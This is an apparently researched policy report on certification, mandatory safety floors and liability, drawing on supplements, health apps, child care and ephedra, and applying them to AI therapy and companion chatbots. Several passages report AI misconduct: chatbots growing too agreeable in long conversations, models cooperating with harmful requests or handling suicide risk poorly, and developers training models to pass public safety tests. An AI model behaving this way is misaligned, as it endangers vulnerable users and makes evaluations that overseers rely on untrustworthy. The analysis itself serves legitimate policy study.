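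Certification marks seem rare on the kinds of products that need them most. Crawford, Avula and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Select Dietary Supplement Products*, bought 30 highly rated immune-support supplements on Amazon, and none had a seal that named a certifier. Crawford, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements*, bought 44 weight-loss products on or near US military bases, and none had a recognized mark. If these 74 products were a random sample, the true share with a mark would probably be below 4%. They were not, and the share is surely higher among ordinary vitamins from large brands.

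Many weight-loss products would have needed a new recipe to qualify for NSF's mark, because the standard behind it limits caffeine to 200 milligrams a serving and 17 of the 44 products listed more. To this extent the mark does what a certificate should, since earning it would cost the makers of the strongest stimulants more than it costs the maker of a plain vitamin C tablet.

But a company can print its own official-looking seal for almost nothing. Sixteen of the 30 immune products had seals with phrases such as "lab tested verified" or "quality guaranteed". A hurried shopper could easily mistake one of these for a genuine certification seal.

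Buyers vary in how much they care about certification. Major League Baseball requires its players to use only certified supplements, because a contaminated one can lead to a failed drug test. NSF has a separate sports mark for such buyers and says it screens those products for 280 banned substances. Most other shoppers have much less at stake than athletes, yet even among athletes, about 20–50% of those surveyed may not consistently choose tested products, according to *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements*.

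### What laboratories find in the bottles

Products without a recognized mark do badly in laboratory tests. Crawford and colleagues found inaccurate labels on 17 of the 30 immune products and 36 of the 44 weight-loss products. Some were missing listed ingredients, and others contained unlisted ones. The tests checked whether each ingredient was present but didn't measure the amount, so they would have missed a product with too little or too much.

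In a 2023 letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, Cohen and colleagues reported tests of 25 brands of gummies sold as melatonin, a hormone that people take to help them sleep. Only three were within 10% of the dose on the label, according to Good Morning America's *Melatonin gummies may not contain what they claim, lab analysis shows*. One contained no melatonin but had 31.3 milligrams of CBD, a compound from cannabis. In the others, the dose ranged from 74% to 347% of the stated amount, according to MDedge. Calls to US poison centers about children who had swallowed melatonin had risen by 530% in ten years, though mislabeling may not be the reason.

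The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement industry's main trade association, objected in *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023) that the analysis was flawed and confused products for adults with products for children. Drug Topics notes that the researchers tested only one sample of each brand. Manufacturers sometimes add extra of an ingredient that decays so that the product still matches its label months later. This could explain a modest excess, but it can't plausibly explain a gummy with more than three times the stated dose.

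Newer tests give similar results. ConsumerLab (2026), which tests supplements and sells the results to subscribers, failed 7 of the 22 multivitamins it selected. NutraIngredients' *SuppCo launches certification to verify actives in dietary supplements* (2026) describes how SuppCo, a company that rates supplements, tested 44 popular products from Amazon. In 22 of them, SuppCo found 0% to 3% of the listed active ingredient.

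Tests that directly compare marked and unmarked products are harder to find. In 2013 Erin LeBlanc and colleagues measured vitamin D in over-the-counter pills from 12 manufacturers and found between 52% and 135% of the stated dose. The one manufacturer with the USP mark generally stated the dose accurately. This is expected, since certifiers test for dose accuracy, but one company is weak evidence. The result also doesn't show that the mark made the company more careful. A mark that only identifies careful companies still helps buyers and gives those companies a reason to stay in the market.

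Shoppers may be able to choose accurately labeled products fairly well without a certification mark. Crawford and colleagues applied a seven-question checklist to the labels of the immune products. One question was whether the product had fewer than six ingredients. Ten of the 13 products that passed had accurate labels, compared with 3 of the 17 that failed.

### Did retailers' rules do more?

A store can require testing of everything it sells, including products from companies that would never apply for a certification mark. CVS did this for supplements in 2019, five years after it stopped selling cigarettes. CVS Health reports that it tested 1,400 supplements from 152 brands and that 7%, or about 98, failed. Each of those had to be relabeled or removed from the shelves. This looks like a clear success, though the numbers are the company's own.

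Amazon's first step, in December 2020, was to require sellers to supply a certificate of analysis, which is a laboratory's report on a product's contents. Crawford and colleagues bought their 30 immune products five months later, and more than half had inaccurate labels. Sellers could choose which sample to send to the laboratory, or use their own laboratory.

In April 2024 Amazon stopped accepting these certificates directly from sellers and began using outside verification companies, according to NutraIngredients' *Amazon updates its dietary supplements seller’s policy* (2024). But Amazon's *Dietary supplements* policy page still allows a seller to give the verifier results from an accredited in-house laboratory.

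Bad products were still on sale two years later. Sherman (2026), in *NOW's testing of vitamin C gummies on Amazon returns 'deeply disappointing results'*, reports on 25 brands that the supplement maker NOW bought in June 2026. Twelve had almost no detectable vitamin C. NOW competes with these brands and deliberately picked ones it suspected, so the 48% failure rate is weak evidence about Amazon as a whole. But the results show that a product with almost none of its main ingredient could still be sold there.

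SuppCo's *What Does It Mean to Truly Test a Supplement?* attributes the problem to how samples are chosen. Most certifiers and marketplaces test what the manufacturer sends them, which shows only that the company can make a good batch. For its own new certificate, SuppCo buys products anonymously. To pass, a product must contain at least 95% of what its label states, and SuppCo publishes failures as well as passes. SuppCo has an obvious interest in criticizing its competitors, and brands pay it a fee, as they paid TRUSTe. Publishing failures should help keep SuppCo honest, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

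Retailers' rules probably did more than voluntary marks where the retailer tested every product and removed the failures. The effect of Amazon's rules is less clear because nobody seems to have tested a random sample of its supplements before and after each change. The share of bad products may have fallen even though many remain. NutraIngredients' *Amazon expands TIC cGMP requirement to all supplement products, plus fast-track option* (2025) describes a further requirement that every supplement seller have an outside organization confirm that it follows good manufacturing practice.

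### Health apps

Certifiers of health apps have missed faults that outsiders then found with simple tests. England's National Health Service opened a Health Apps Library in 2013 and presented the listed apps as safe and trustworthy. Kit Huckvale and colleagues tested 79 of them and reported the results in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (2015). They entered invented personal details and intercepted whatever each app sent over the internet. Thirty-five apps sent information that could identify the user, and 23 of those sent it without encryption. Four of the 23 also sent health information unencrypted. No app encrypted the personal details stored on the phone.

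The study covered only apps in the library, so unlike Edelman's study of websites, it can't show that certified apps were worse than others. But the NHS could have run the same checks before it listed the apps. It closed the library in 2015.

Happtique, an American company with roots in New York's hospital association, charged developers to certify their apps and announced its first 19 in December 2013. Within days, Harold Smith, a software developer, reported in a blog post that two of the apps stored or sent sensitive information without proper protection. Happtique suspended the program and never recovered as a certifier because, unlike TRUSTe, it had not built up goodwill through years of having respectable members.

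The schemes that replaced these rely more on institutional buyers. Since 2021 NHS organizations have used the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria to assess a company's evidence on clinical safety, data protection, security and other matters. A company that can't supply this evidence may lose the sale. ORCHA, a British firm, reviews thousands of apps and sells its findings to health services. Neither scheme has much effect on apps that teenagers download directly.

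Germany offers a much larger reward. Doctors there can prescribe apps from an official list, and public health insurers pay for them. To keep an app on the list, its developer must show that it benefits patients, usually with a trial. Developers can still sell unlisted apps, so the scheme works like a certificate even though the government runs it. Such a scheme would have given a careful company such as Woebot a way to earn back the cost of its trials.

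### Certificates and outside tests of AI

AI companies can already pay to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organization manages the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. An outside auditor checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. Like Responsible Care's codes, the standard covers what a company does but sets no limit on how often its product may harm someone. A company could follow all its procedures and its chatbot could still become too agreeable in long conversations, as Yara's did.

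Other organizations evaluate AI companies or their models without certifying them. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that grades the leading companies. Common Sense Media rates chatbots for children. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models.

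| | Who pays | Who decides what to publish | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company, apart from the certificate itself | Management procedures |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | METR, with free access from OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI had to approve the report | Whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own |
| *AI Safety Index* | The Future of Life Institute | The institute | Company policies, published test results and survey answers |
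| Common Sense Media's ratings | Common Sense Media | Common Sense Media | Conversations with researchers posing as children |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | Each company paid for its own tests | The company that ran the tests | The rival's models, with some safeguards switched off |

METR avoided TRUSTe's main weakness because it took no fee from OpenAI. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5, as METR disclosed in the report. Even if OpenAI changed nothing, readers can't rule out that METR wrote more cautiously because it needed approval. A company that controls access can also decline to invite back an evaluator that criticized it. The value of the outside reviews Anthropic promises for some of its risk reports will likewise depend on who pays the reviewers, who approves what they publish, and who controls their access.

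Common Sense Media can test products without anyone's permission because its researchers use them as customers would. It rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for mental health support even though it has worked with OpenAI on advice for families since 2024, which might have made it lenient. Its findings may also affect which products are sold, and could be why Youper left the app stores.

Uninvited testers can't read a company's internal incident reports or test a model before release, so they can judge a therapy app better than a model that might help someone build a weapon. The *AI Safety Index* has to rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Its highest overall grade in July 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic. A company may earn a better grade by writing good policies, and nobody has shown that companies with better grades cause less harm.

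Rivals have the skill to test each other's products and a motive to find faults, as the supplement maker NOW does with vitamin gummies. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Both results were unfavorable to the company that built the models. But the two companies had agreed to test each other, and a careless developer has no reason to do so.

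Any certificate for a chatbot would also go out of date quickly. SuppCo retests supplements once a year, but a chatbot certifier would need to repeat its tests with each new version. GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5 on self-harm and suicide in the comparison with Ash, so a seal that OpenAI had earned with GPT-5 would have misled people about GPT-5.1. The certifier would also need to test the product that customers use, since a company can change the instructions and filters around a model without changing the model. Automated tests such as VERA-MH, which simulates conversations with users at risk of suicide, make this affordable, but developers can train their models to pass if the questions are public.

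The cost of certification could still be a problem for small firms, which have fewer users to spread it over. An expensive certificate might push out a careful start-up like Yara, while a careless large company could easily afford it.

Users also have to care about the seal, and many chatbots are free, so a certified one can't easily charge more. Businesses that buy AI are more likely to ask for proof. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, sells them a standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance together. If the insurer has to pay when a certified agent fails, it loses money from lax audits, whereas TRUSTe earned fees from its lax reviews.

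App stores are the closest thing consumers have to CVS. Apple and Google could require independent tests of every companion or therapy app and remove those that fail. This would reach developers who would never apply for a certificate. The stores would have to avoid Amazon's mistake of accepting whatever results the seller supplies. Even then, users could reach many of the same chatbots through a web browser.

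## Would a mandatory floor help, or push out the careful firms?

Unlike certification, a mandatory floor also covers developers who never apply to be certified. But if lawmakers set it too high or apply it to the wrong products, it can remove the safer products and leave the riskier ones on sale.

### How a floor stops the spiral

In the invented market of five chatbots described earlier, firms left one after another until only the most dangerous remained, with 10 harms per 10,000 users a year. Suppose the law bans any chatbot with a harm rate above 4. Only the two safest firms can stay. Users who know about the law will pay $115, the average of what the two products are worth to them. The safest firm spends $120 per user, so it still leaves. The other spends $100 and can charge $105 once it is alone, so it stays, and the market settles at 4 harms instead of 10.

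A floor can also bring good suppliers back, as in the earlier example of Leland's doctors. Their quality runs from 0 to 1, and everyone better than 0.5 leaves for other work. Suppose the state licenses only doctors whose quality is at least 0.2. Patients know the worst doctors have gone, so they pay more. Higher pay attracts better doctors, which raises pay again, until doctors between 0.2 and 0.65 are practicing. Average quality rises from 0.25 to 0.43. There are 9% fewer doctors, but the total gain from their work (its true value to patients minus what the doctors give up) is 24% higher.

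A floor of 0.5 is too high. It attracts doctors of quality up to 0.81, but 38% fewer doctors practice, and the total gain is 19% lower than with no floor. Leland warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high. Metzger found that licensing is not always desirable when better suppliers give up less by staying, so a lemons problem alone does not justify a floor.

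According to Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably work better than licensing, even where licensing helps. A certificate informs buyers and still lets them choose something cheaper. This argument is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, because they don't get to choose.

### Who gains and who loses

A floor can improve even the products that already meet it. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modeled firms that choose their quality and then compete on price. Higher quality costs more to develop, regardless of how many customers a firm has. Firms prefer to offer different levels of quality to limit price competition. A floor forces the low-quality firm to improve, which makes it a closer competitor. The high-quality firm then raises its own quality, but this only partly restores the gap. Prices fall relative to quality,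 every buyer is better off, and more people buy.

AI safety shares some of these features, since much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. But the result depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) found that even a mild floor reduces total welfare if firms compete on quantity rather than price. AI companies could fit either model. They can often serve another customer cheaply, which favors price competition, but they also have to secure computing capacity in advance.

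More buyers can also mean more harm. If a floor cuts the harm rate from 6 to 4 per 10,000 users but the number of users grows by more than half, total harm rises even though every product is safer.

A mandatory floor makes some buyers worse off. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a license as a minimum amount of training. Licensing tends to benefit customers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who would have been content with less. It may raise the total benefit when customers can't observe training, but when they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Chatbot users can't see how much care a developer takes, which favors a floor. It would hurt people who wanted a cheap pastime and were never at much risk.

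### What a floor does to total harm

In the earlier example, a careful firm had 100,000 users and a harm rate of 2 per 10,000, and its rivals had 300,000 users and a rate of 6. A floor of 4 that every rival meets would cut total harm from 200 to 140. If the careful firm then left and 80% of its users switched to rivals, harm would rise by 12 instead of 28, and the break-even diversion rate would be a half instead of a third. But the floor might also raise the actual diversion rate, since users may switch more readily if they know that every remaining product meets a standard.

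Now suppose the floor is 2. The rivals can't meet it, so they close. Half of their users move to the careful firm and half to suppliers beyond the law's reach, which have a harm rate of 10.

| Floor | Users of products that comply or need not | Users of products outside the law | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 per 10,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 140 |
| 2 per 10,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 200 |

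The stricter floor achieves nothing. If more than half of the rivals' users had gone outside the law, it would have done more harm than having no floor.

More generally, let a be the average harm rate before the floor, f the rate that the floor allows, o the rate among suppliers outside it, and u the share of all users who end up outside. If nobody stops using such products and every product inside just meets the standard, the floor reduces total harm when

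u < (a − f)/(o − f)

For the stricter floor, this is 3/8, or 150,000 of the 400,000 users. With a lower f, more users can go outside before the benefit disappears, but they also have more reason to go.

### Evidence from child care

American states regulate child care centers more strictly than home daycares, and often don't regulate care by relatives at all. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2005) used census records from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to study what happened in local markets when states changed their rules.

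Lowering the limit on infants per staff member by one, from an average of about 4.4, reduced the number of child care centers in a typical market by 9% to 11%. The remaining centers did not hire more staff to compensate. The losses were concentrated in poorer areas. In the richest areas, the number of centers seems to have risen, perhaps because parents there would pay more for care they trusted. The share of centers good enough to earn accreditation increased.

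Some of the displaced children went to home day care. Revenue in those homes rose when states tightened staffing rules for centers. The homes in the study had no employees, so each carer probably looked after more children.

Injuries followed a similar pattern. Currie and Hotz's *Accidents Will Happen* found that requiring carers to have training beyond high school reduced both fatal and nonfatal accidents. The 2004 published version also found that higher education requirements for directors reduced injuries but pushed some children out of regulated care and into settings where they faced a higher risk. A floor for chatbots could likewise reduce harm while pushing some users to riskier products, and switching chatbots is much easier than finding a new babysitter.

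### The boundary problem

Lawmakers have to define which products a floor covers, and they may be tempted to use the word "therapy." Illinois did so in its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025. The act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but not to communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions.

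For software, this is closer to a ban than a floor. Only a person can hold the license, so no amount of evidence would qualify a chatbot to offer therapy. The act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so whether a product is exempt depends heavily on how the company describes it. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. As Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the rules therefore cover psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists.

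Companies responded differently. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that the therapy app Ash blocked Illinois users and showed them a message urging them to email their legislators. In it, the company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick stayed, but changed its website's description of the product from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found parts of the law "very muddy".

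Ash scored best when its maker compared it with general-purpose models, and Earkick did worse than ChatGPT when the psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested them. If those results are reliable, Illinois lost a safer product and kept a riskier one under a new description. Even by the maker's own scores, though, blocking Ash would raise harm only if more than 12% of its users moved to a general-purpose model.

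The law also worries researchers who want to prove that a chatbot works. A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot and tested it on people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used it. A human monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, told Shastri that Illinois had no clear pathway for showing that an app is safe and effective. Even with human supervision, Therabot would seem to break the rule against letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

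Other states have followed anyway. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. According to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026), a California bill by state senator Steve Padilla would let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. Utah chose instead to let therapy chatbots operate if they protect health information and disclose that they aren't human.

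Licensing laws can sometimes apply to a general platform. *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) reports that the state sued Character.AI over characters that posed as psychiatrists. This approach depends on a bot claiming to be a professional, so a chatbot that gives the same advice without making that claim is harder to sue.

### Has anyone measured the effect of the bans?

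Nobody seems to have measured whether the Illinois law changed how many people use chatbots for mental health support or how many come to harm. Because states passed their bans at different times, researchers could use the method that Brown and colleagues used to study adult websites. They could compare the time people spend on therapy apps, companion apps and general-purpose chatbots in states with and without a ban. This would give a diversion rate and show whether Ash's users in Illinois switched to ChatGPT, turned to a human or did neither.

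Suicide statistics would be much less useful. Illinois has roughly 1,500 suicides a year, and chance can move that number by about 5% in either direction. If the law prevented or caused 20 deaths, the effect would not show up. Researchers would do better to ask people who lost access to an app whether they found other help and how they were doing.

### Floors that don't depend on the label

A rule can instead apply to what a product does, who uses it, or how large its developer is.

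| Rule | What brings a product under it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's therapy law | An offer of therapy | General-purpose chatbots and "self-care" apps |
| FDA device rules | A claim to diagnose or treat a condition | The same products |
| California's and New York's companion laws | An ongoing, humanlike relationship with the user | Chatbots that people consult briefly in a crisis |
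| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model's range of uses, with extra duties for the most capable | Faults that an app maker adds to a model |
| Illinois's audit law | The size of the developer | Small developers |

California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whatever their makers call them. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and regularly remind known minors to take a break. New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, also requires a crisis protocol and repeated reminders that the companion isn't human. ChatGPT remembers its users and many people confide in it, so it could arguably fall under either law.

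These rules have spread faster than the therapy bans. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website, counts twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states by late October. They require crisis referrals and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. This is a low floor, because a chatbot could refer a suicidal user to a hotline once, change the subject when the user declines, and still do little to keep that person safe.

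The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which depends heavily on what the company claims. A developer that says its chatbot treats depression needs evidence and usually clearance, while one that offers "wellness" usually doesn't. This rule was very costly for Woebot. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss a prescription chatbot for depression, the agency had not yet authorized any mental health device that used generative AI. Because companies can avoid this floor by claiming less, it gives careful developers a reason to stop running trials.

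The EU has gone further with general-purpose models, the main substitute for a therapy app that has shut down. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce its risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act separately bans anyone, including small developers, from using AI to exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm.

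Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share or search for content, so it might not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. This would help against a chatbot that encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime, but not against one that is merely too agreeable.

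Illinois also set a floor for the largest AI companies, in a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The therapy law puts pressure on specialists and this one on the largest companies, but small companion apps fall between the two. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes states passing such laws despite President Trump's warning not to regulate AI.

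Any of these definitions can fail, but a definition based on function suits therapy and companionship best because it covers the products users switch to. Capability is the better test for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the danger comes from what the model can do.

### Enforcement

A legal minimum has little effect if suppliers ignore it. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) visited 154 popular adult websites from within four European countries that have age-check rules. They found checks on 69 of the sites from the UK, 38 from France, 7 from Germany and 4 from Italy. Many of these checks were easy to fool. The busiest sites were only somewhat more likely to have them.

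The gap between 45% of sites in Britain and 3% of the same sites in Italy suggests that enforcement matters a great deal. The comparison is imperfect, because the countries' rules differ and took effect at different times. Still, the sites had the technology to check ages and often used it only where they had to.

Weak enforcement can make adverse selection worse. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, note that a site that complies pays for age checks and loses adults who would rather leave than complete one. A site that ignores the law avoids the cost and can pick up those visitors, as XVideos and XNXX did in the United States. A mandatory floor for chatbots that only the careful firms obeyed would shift users to their rivals in the same way.

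American courts will allow some of this burden. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law six to three, holding that such a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Rules that protect children from companion chatbots would have a reasonable chance of passing that test. A ban on what a chatbot may say to adults about their feelings might be harder to defend.

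Small foreign developers are hard to police one at a time. Seewa AI, the Paris companion app, earned about $100 a month. A $10,000 fine would equal more than eight years of its revenue, but a regulator in Illinois would have to notice the app and then collect the fine from someone in France. The developer could also close the app and release another under a new name.

Regulators can reach these developers through the larger companies they depend on. Apple and Google can remove an app, and the company that supplies the underlying model can cut off access. In 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub, and within days the site removed every video from unverified uploaders. Under the Online Safety Act, British courts can order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site that breaks the rules. These methods work best against businesses and have little effect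 on a free website that takes no payments. They also give a few large companies a lot of power over what others can sell.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to cover with a floor. The developer can't recall or repair the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. OpenCharacter let its users connect such models. A floor can still apply to a company that hosts an open-weight model or builds an app on it, but not in practice to someone who runs one on a home computer. For therapy and companionship this may be tolerable, since most people won't set up their own model. But a few people are enough to cause harm through hacking or biological weapons, so for those uses a floor would have to apply before the developer publishes the model.

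### Cost

Economists have plenty of evidence that licensing can do more harm than good. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing destroyed 12% of the combined benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation. Customers bore 30% of the loss. They valued the licensed services more, but only enough to offset 80% of the rise in prices.

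States disagree about whether to license these occupations, so the case for licensing them was probably weak to begin with. The effects looked better in occupations that more states license. The calculation also covers only workers and customers. If a floor prevents an attack on a hospital, the benefit to patients would have to be added. The cost objection seems strong for a tarot chatbot but weak for a model that can find security flaws in hospital software.

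### Large firms

A floor can also protect big companies from competition, because small ones find it hardest to pay for compliance, as they do for a certificate. Hotz and Xiao found that child care rules discouraged new centers and drove existing ones out of the market. Leland's warning applies here too. The leading AI companies know the most about testing, so governments will want their advice, but they would benefit from a standard only they could afford.

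Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Illinois did for its audits, but then the floor doesn't cover companion apps run by one person. A better answer is to make compliance cheap. A government could pay for a standard set of simulated conversations and run them on any chatbot with more than a few thousand users, keeping some of the questions secret. A careful start-up would then pay almost nothing to show that it meets the floor. These tests would not suit the most capable models, which need longer and more expensive investigations, but few small companies build those.

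### Lost access to help

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that, given the shortage of therapists and the cost of seeing one, well-designed chatbots could help people before they reach a crisis, but that such chatbots weren't on the market. If a ban leaves people with no help at all, those who stop using chatbots could be harmed at a higher rate than those who use them. Child care rules affect poorer areas most, and a therapy ban could do the same, since people with money can still pay for a therapist.

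Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the law, answers that therapy requires empathy and clinical judgment that AI can't yet replicate. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, says a shortage of therapists doesn't justify giving people with serious problems a bot. These are good arguments against treating a chatbot as equal to a therapist, but they are less convincing for a ban that leaves ChatGPT available, because many people who lose a therapy app will talk to a different bot.

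A floor could preserve access by letting a developer operate while it collects evidence. Germany already allows some health apps onto its official list provisionally, usually for a year, while their makers finish a trial. A state could give therapy chatbots a similar license if they passed basic safety tests, had people monitoring risky conversations as Therabot did, and reported serious incidents. It could then withdraw the license from any that failed to show a benefit. This would cost more to run than a ban and would mean accepting some harm during the trial period, but people who use general-purpose chatbots for therapy already face that risk without anyone collecting the evidence.

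Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that people may be hurt while governments wait for conclusive evidence. A floor that expires after two or three years unless lawmakers renew it would reduce the risk of locking in bad rules, particularly if the law also paid for a study of where users went.

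## Would liability make the remaining firms careful?

Unlike a minimum safety standard, liability doesn't require lawmakers to decide in advance how safe a product must be. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if officials don't know about that precaution. But this works only if victims sue and the firm can afford to pay them.

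### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their own risks than the government does. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for all the harm they might do, or when they would probably not be sued for it.

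Chatbot developers know more about their products than any agency does, which favors liability. But two other facts favor regulation. Some companion apps have a single owner with hardly any money. And because a suicide usually has several possible causes, a family may struggle to prove that a chatbot was one of them.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care. Regulators don't know exactly how dangerous each firm is, so a common standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. Lawsuits are too weak a threat to firms that might never face one or couldn't pay. Using both is generally better. The standard can then be somewhat lower, because the risk of being sued pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

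### Firms that can't pay

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analyzed how this affects the care a firm takes.

Suppose a chatbot company has a 20% chance each year of causing a loss of $100 million, and a precaution costing $3 million would reduce the chance to 10%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a company with $100 million in assets will take it. But a company with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that. The precaution saves it only 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, so it won't spend the $3 million. A company needs more than $30 million in assets before the precaution pays for itself.

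| $ million a year | Large company, with the precaution | Small company, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 3 | 0 |
| Damages it expects to pay | 10 | 4 |
| Total cost to the company | 13 | 4 |
| Harm it expects to cause | 10 | 20 |

The small company does twice as much harm at less than a third of the cost. If courts awarded no damages, care would put the large company at a disadvantage of $3 million a year, and liability raises that to $9 million. Liability can therefore drive out the careful firm. If the two companies have equally many users and the large one leaves, total harm rises when more than half of its users move to the small one.

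Liability doesn't always favor careless companies. It does in the example because the large, careful company can lose five times as much in court as the small one, which is only twice as likely to cause the loss. If the small company were more than five times as likely to cause it, lawsuits would cost it more on average than they cost the large one.

Whether the small company takes the precaution also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The small company could then avoid an expected $4 million in damages by spending $3 million on the precaution, so it would do so. Shavell found that, for this reason, judgment-proof firms are generally less of a problem under negligence.

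Firms can also arrange to have little to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as large companies left hazardous work to smaller ones. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, note that firms without enough wealth may file for bankruptcy as soon as a major accident happens, so they are unlikely to choose the right scale of operation or level of care.

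Large firms can be careless for a related reason. If only one victim in five wins damages, a company with plenty of money expects to pay $20 million for a $100 million loss, and the precaution is no longer worth its cost to the company. No company could pay in full for the worst disasters. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI developer worth $500 billion that helped cause a similar pandemic could pay about 3% of that.

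### Ephedra

Ephedra is a plant stimulant that supplement companies sold for weight loss and energy. In 2001 it made up less than 1% of US herbal product sales, but poison centers linked it to 64% of the bad reactions to herbs they recorded. The FDA had proposed dose limits in 1997 and withdrew most of the proposal in 2000. US supplement law put the burden on the agency to prove a product was dangerous, so insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers acted before the FDA did.

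As lawsuits accumulated, insurers charged ephedra sellers more or refused to cover them. Twinlab and Herbalife, two large companies with many other products, decided in 2002 to stop selling ephedra. GNC, the biggest chain of supplement stores, stopped selling it in mid-2003. The FDA's ban took effect on April 12, 2004.

Metabolife, which had built its business on an ephedra pill, kept selling the stimulant longer, as did NVE, the maker of Stacker 2. Congress's audit office found records of 14,684 health complaints in Metabolife's files, including 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths. NVE sued to stop the ban. Both companies filed for bankruptcy in 2005, facing lawsuits over ephedra.

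Liability therefore drove out the sellers with other business to protect and left some that depended on the product. This fits Shavell's model only in part, because Metabolife was a large company with a lot to lose. It may have thought it would win in court. In 2002 an Alabama jury ordered it to pay four plaintiffs $4.1 million, but an appeals court threw out the verdict in 2005 because the expert evidence on causation was too weak.

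There is no sign that these exits raised total harm. Poison centers recorded 10,326 ephedra cases in 2002, the peak year, and 180 in 2013. The decline began before the ban, while sellers were leaving, but baseball pitcher Steve Bechler's death in February 2003 had also frightened customers. Some users later moved to other stimulants, including DMAA, which the FDA began warning companies about in 2012. Twinlab's ephedra wasn't obviously safer than Metabolife's, so customers who switched between them may have faced much the same risk.

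### Vaccine makers

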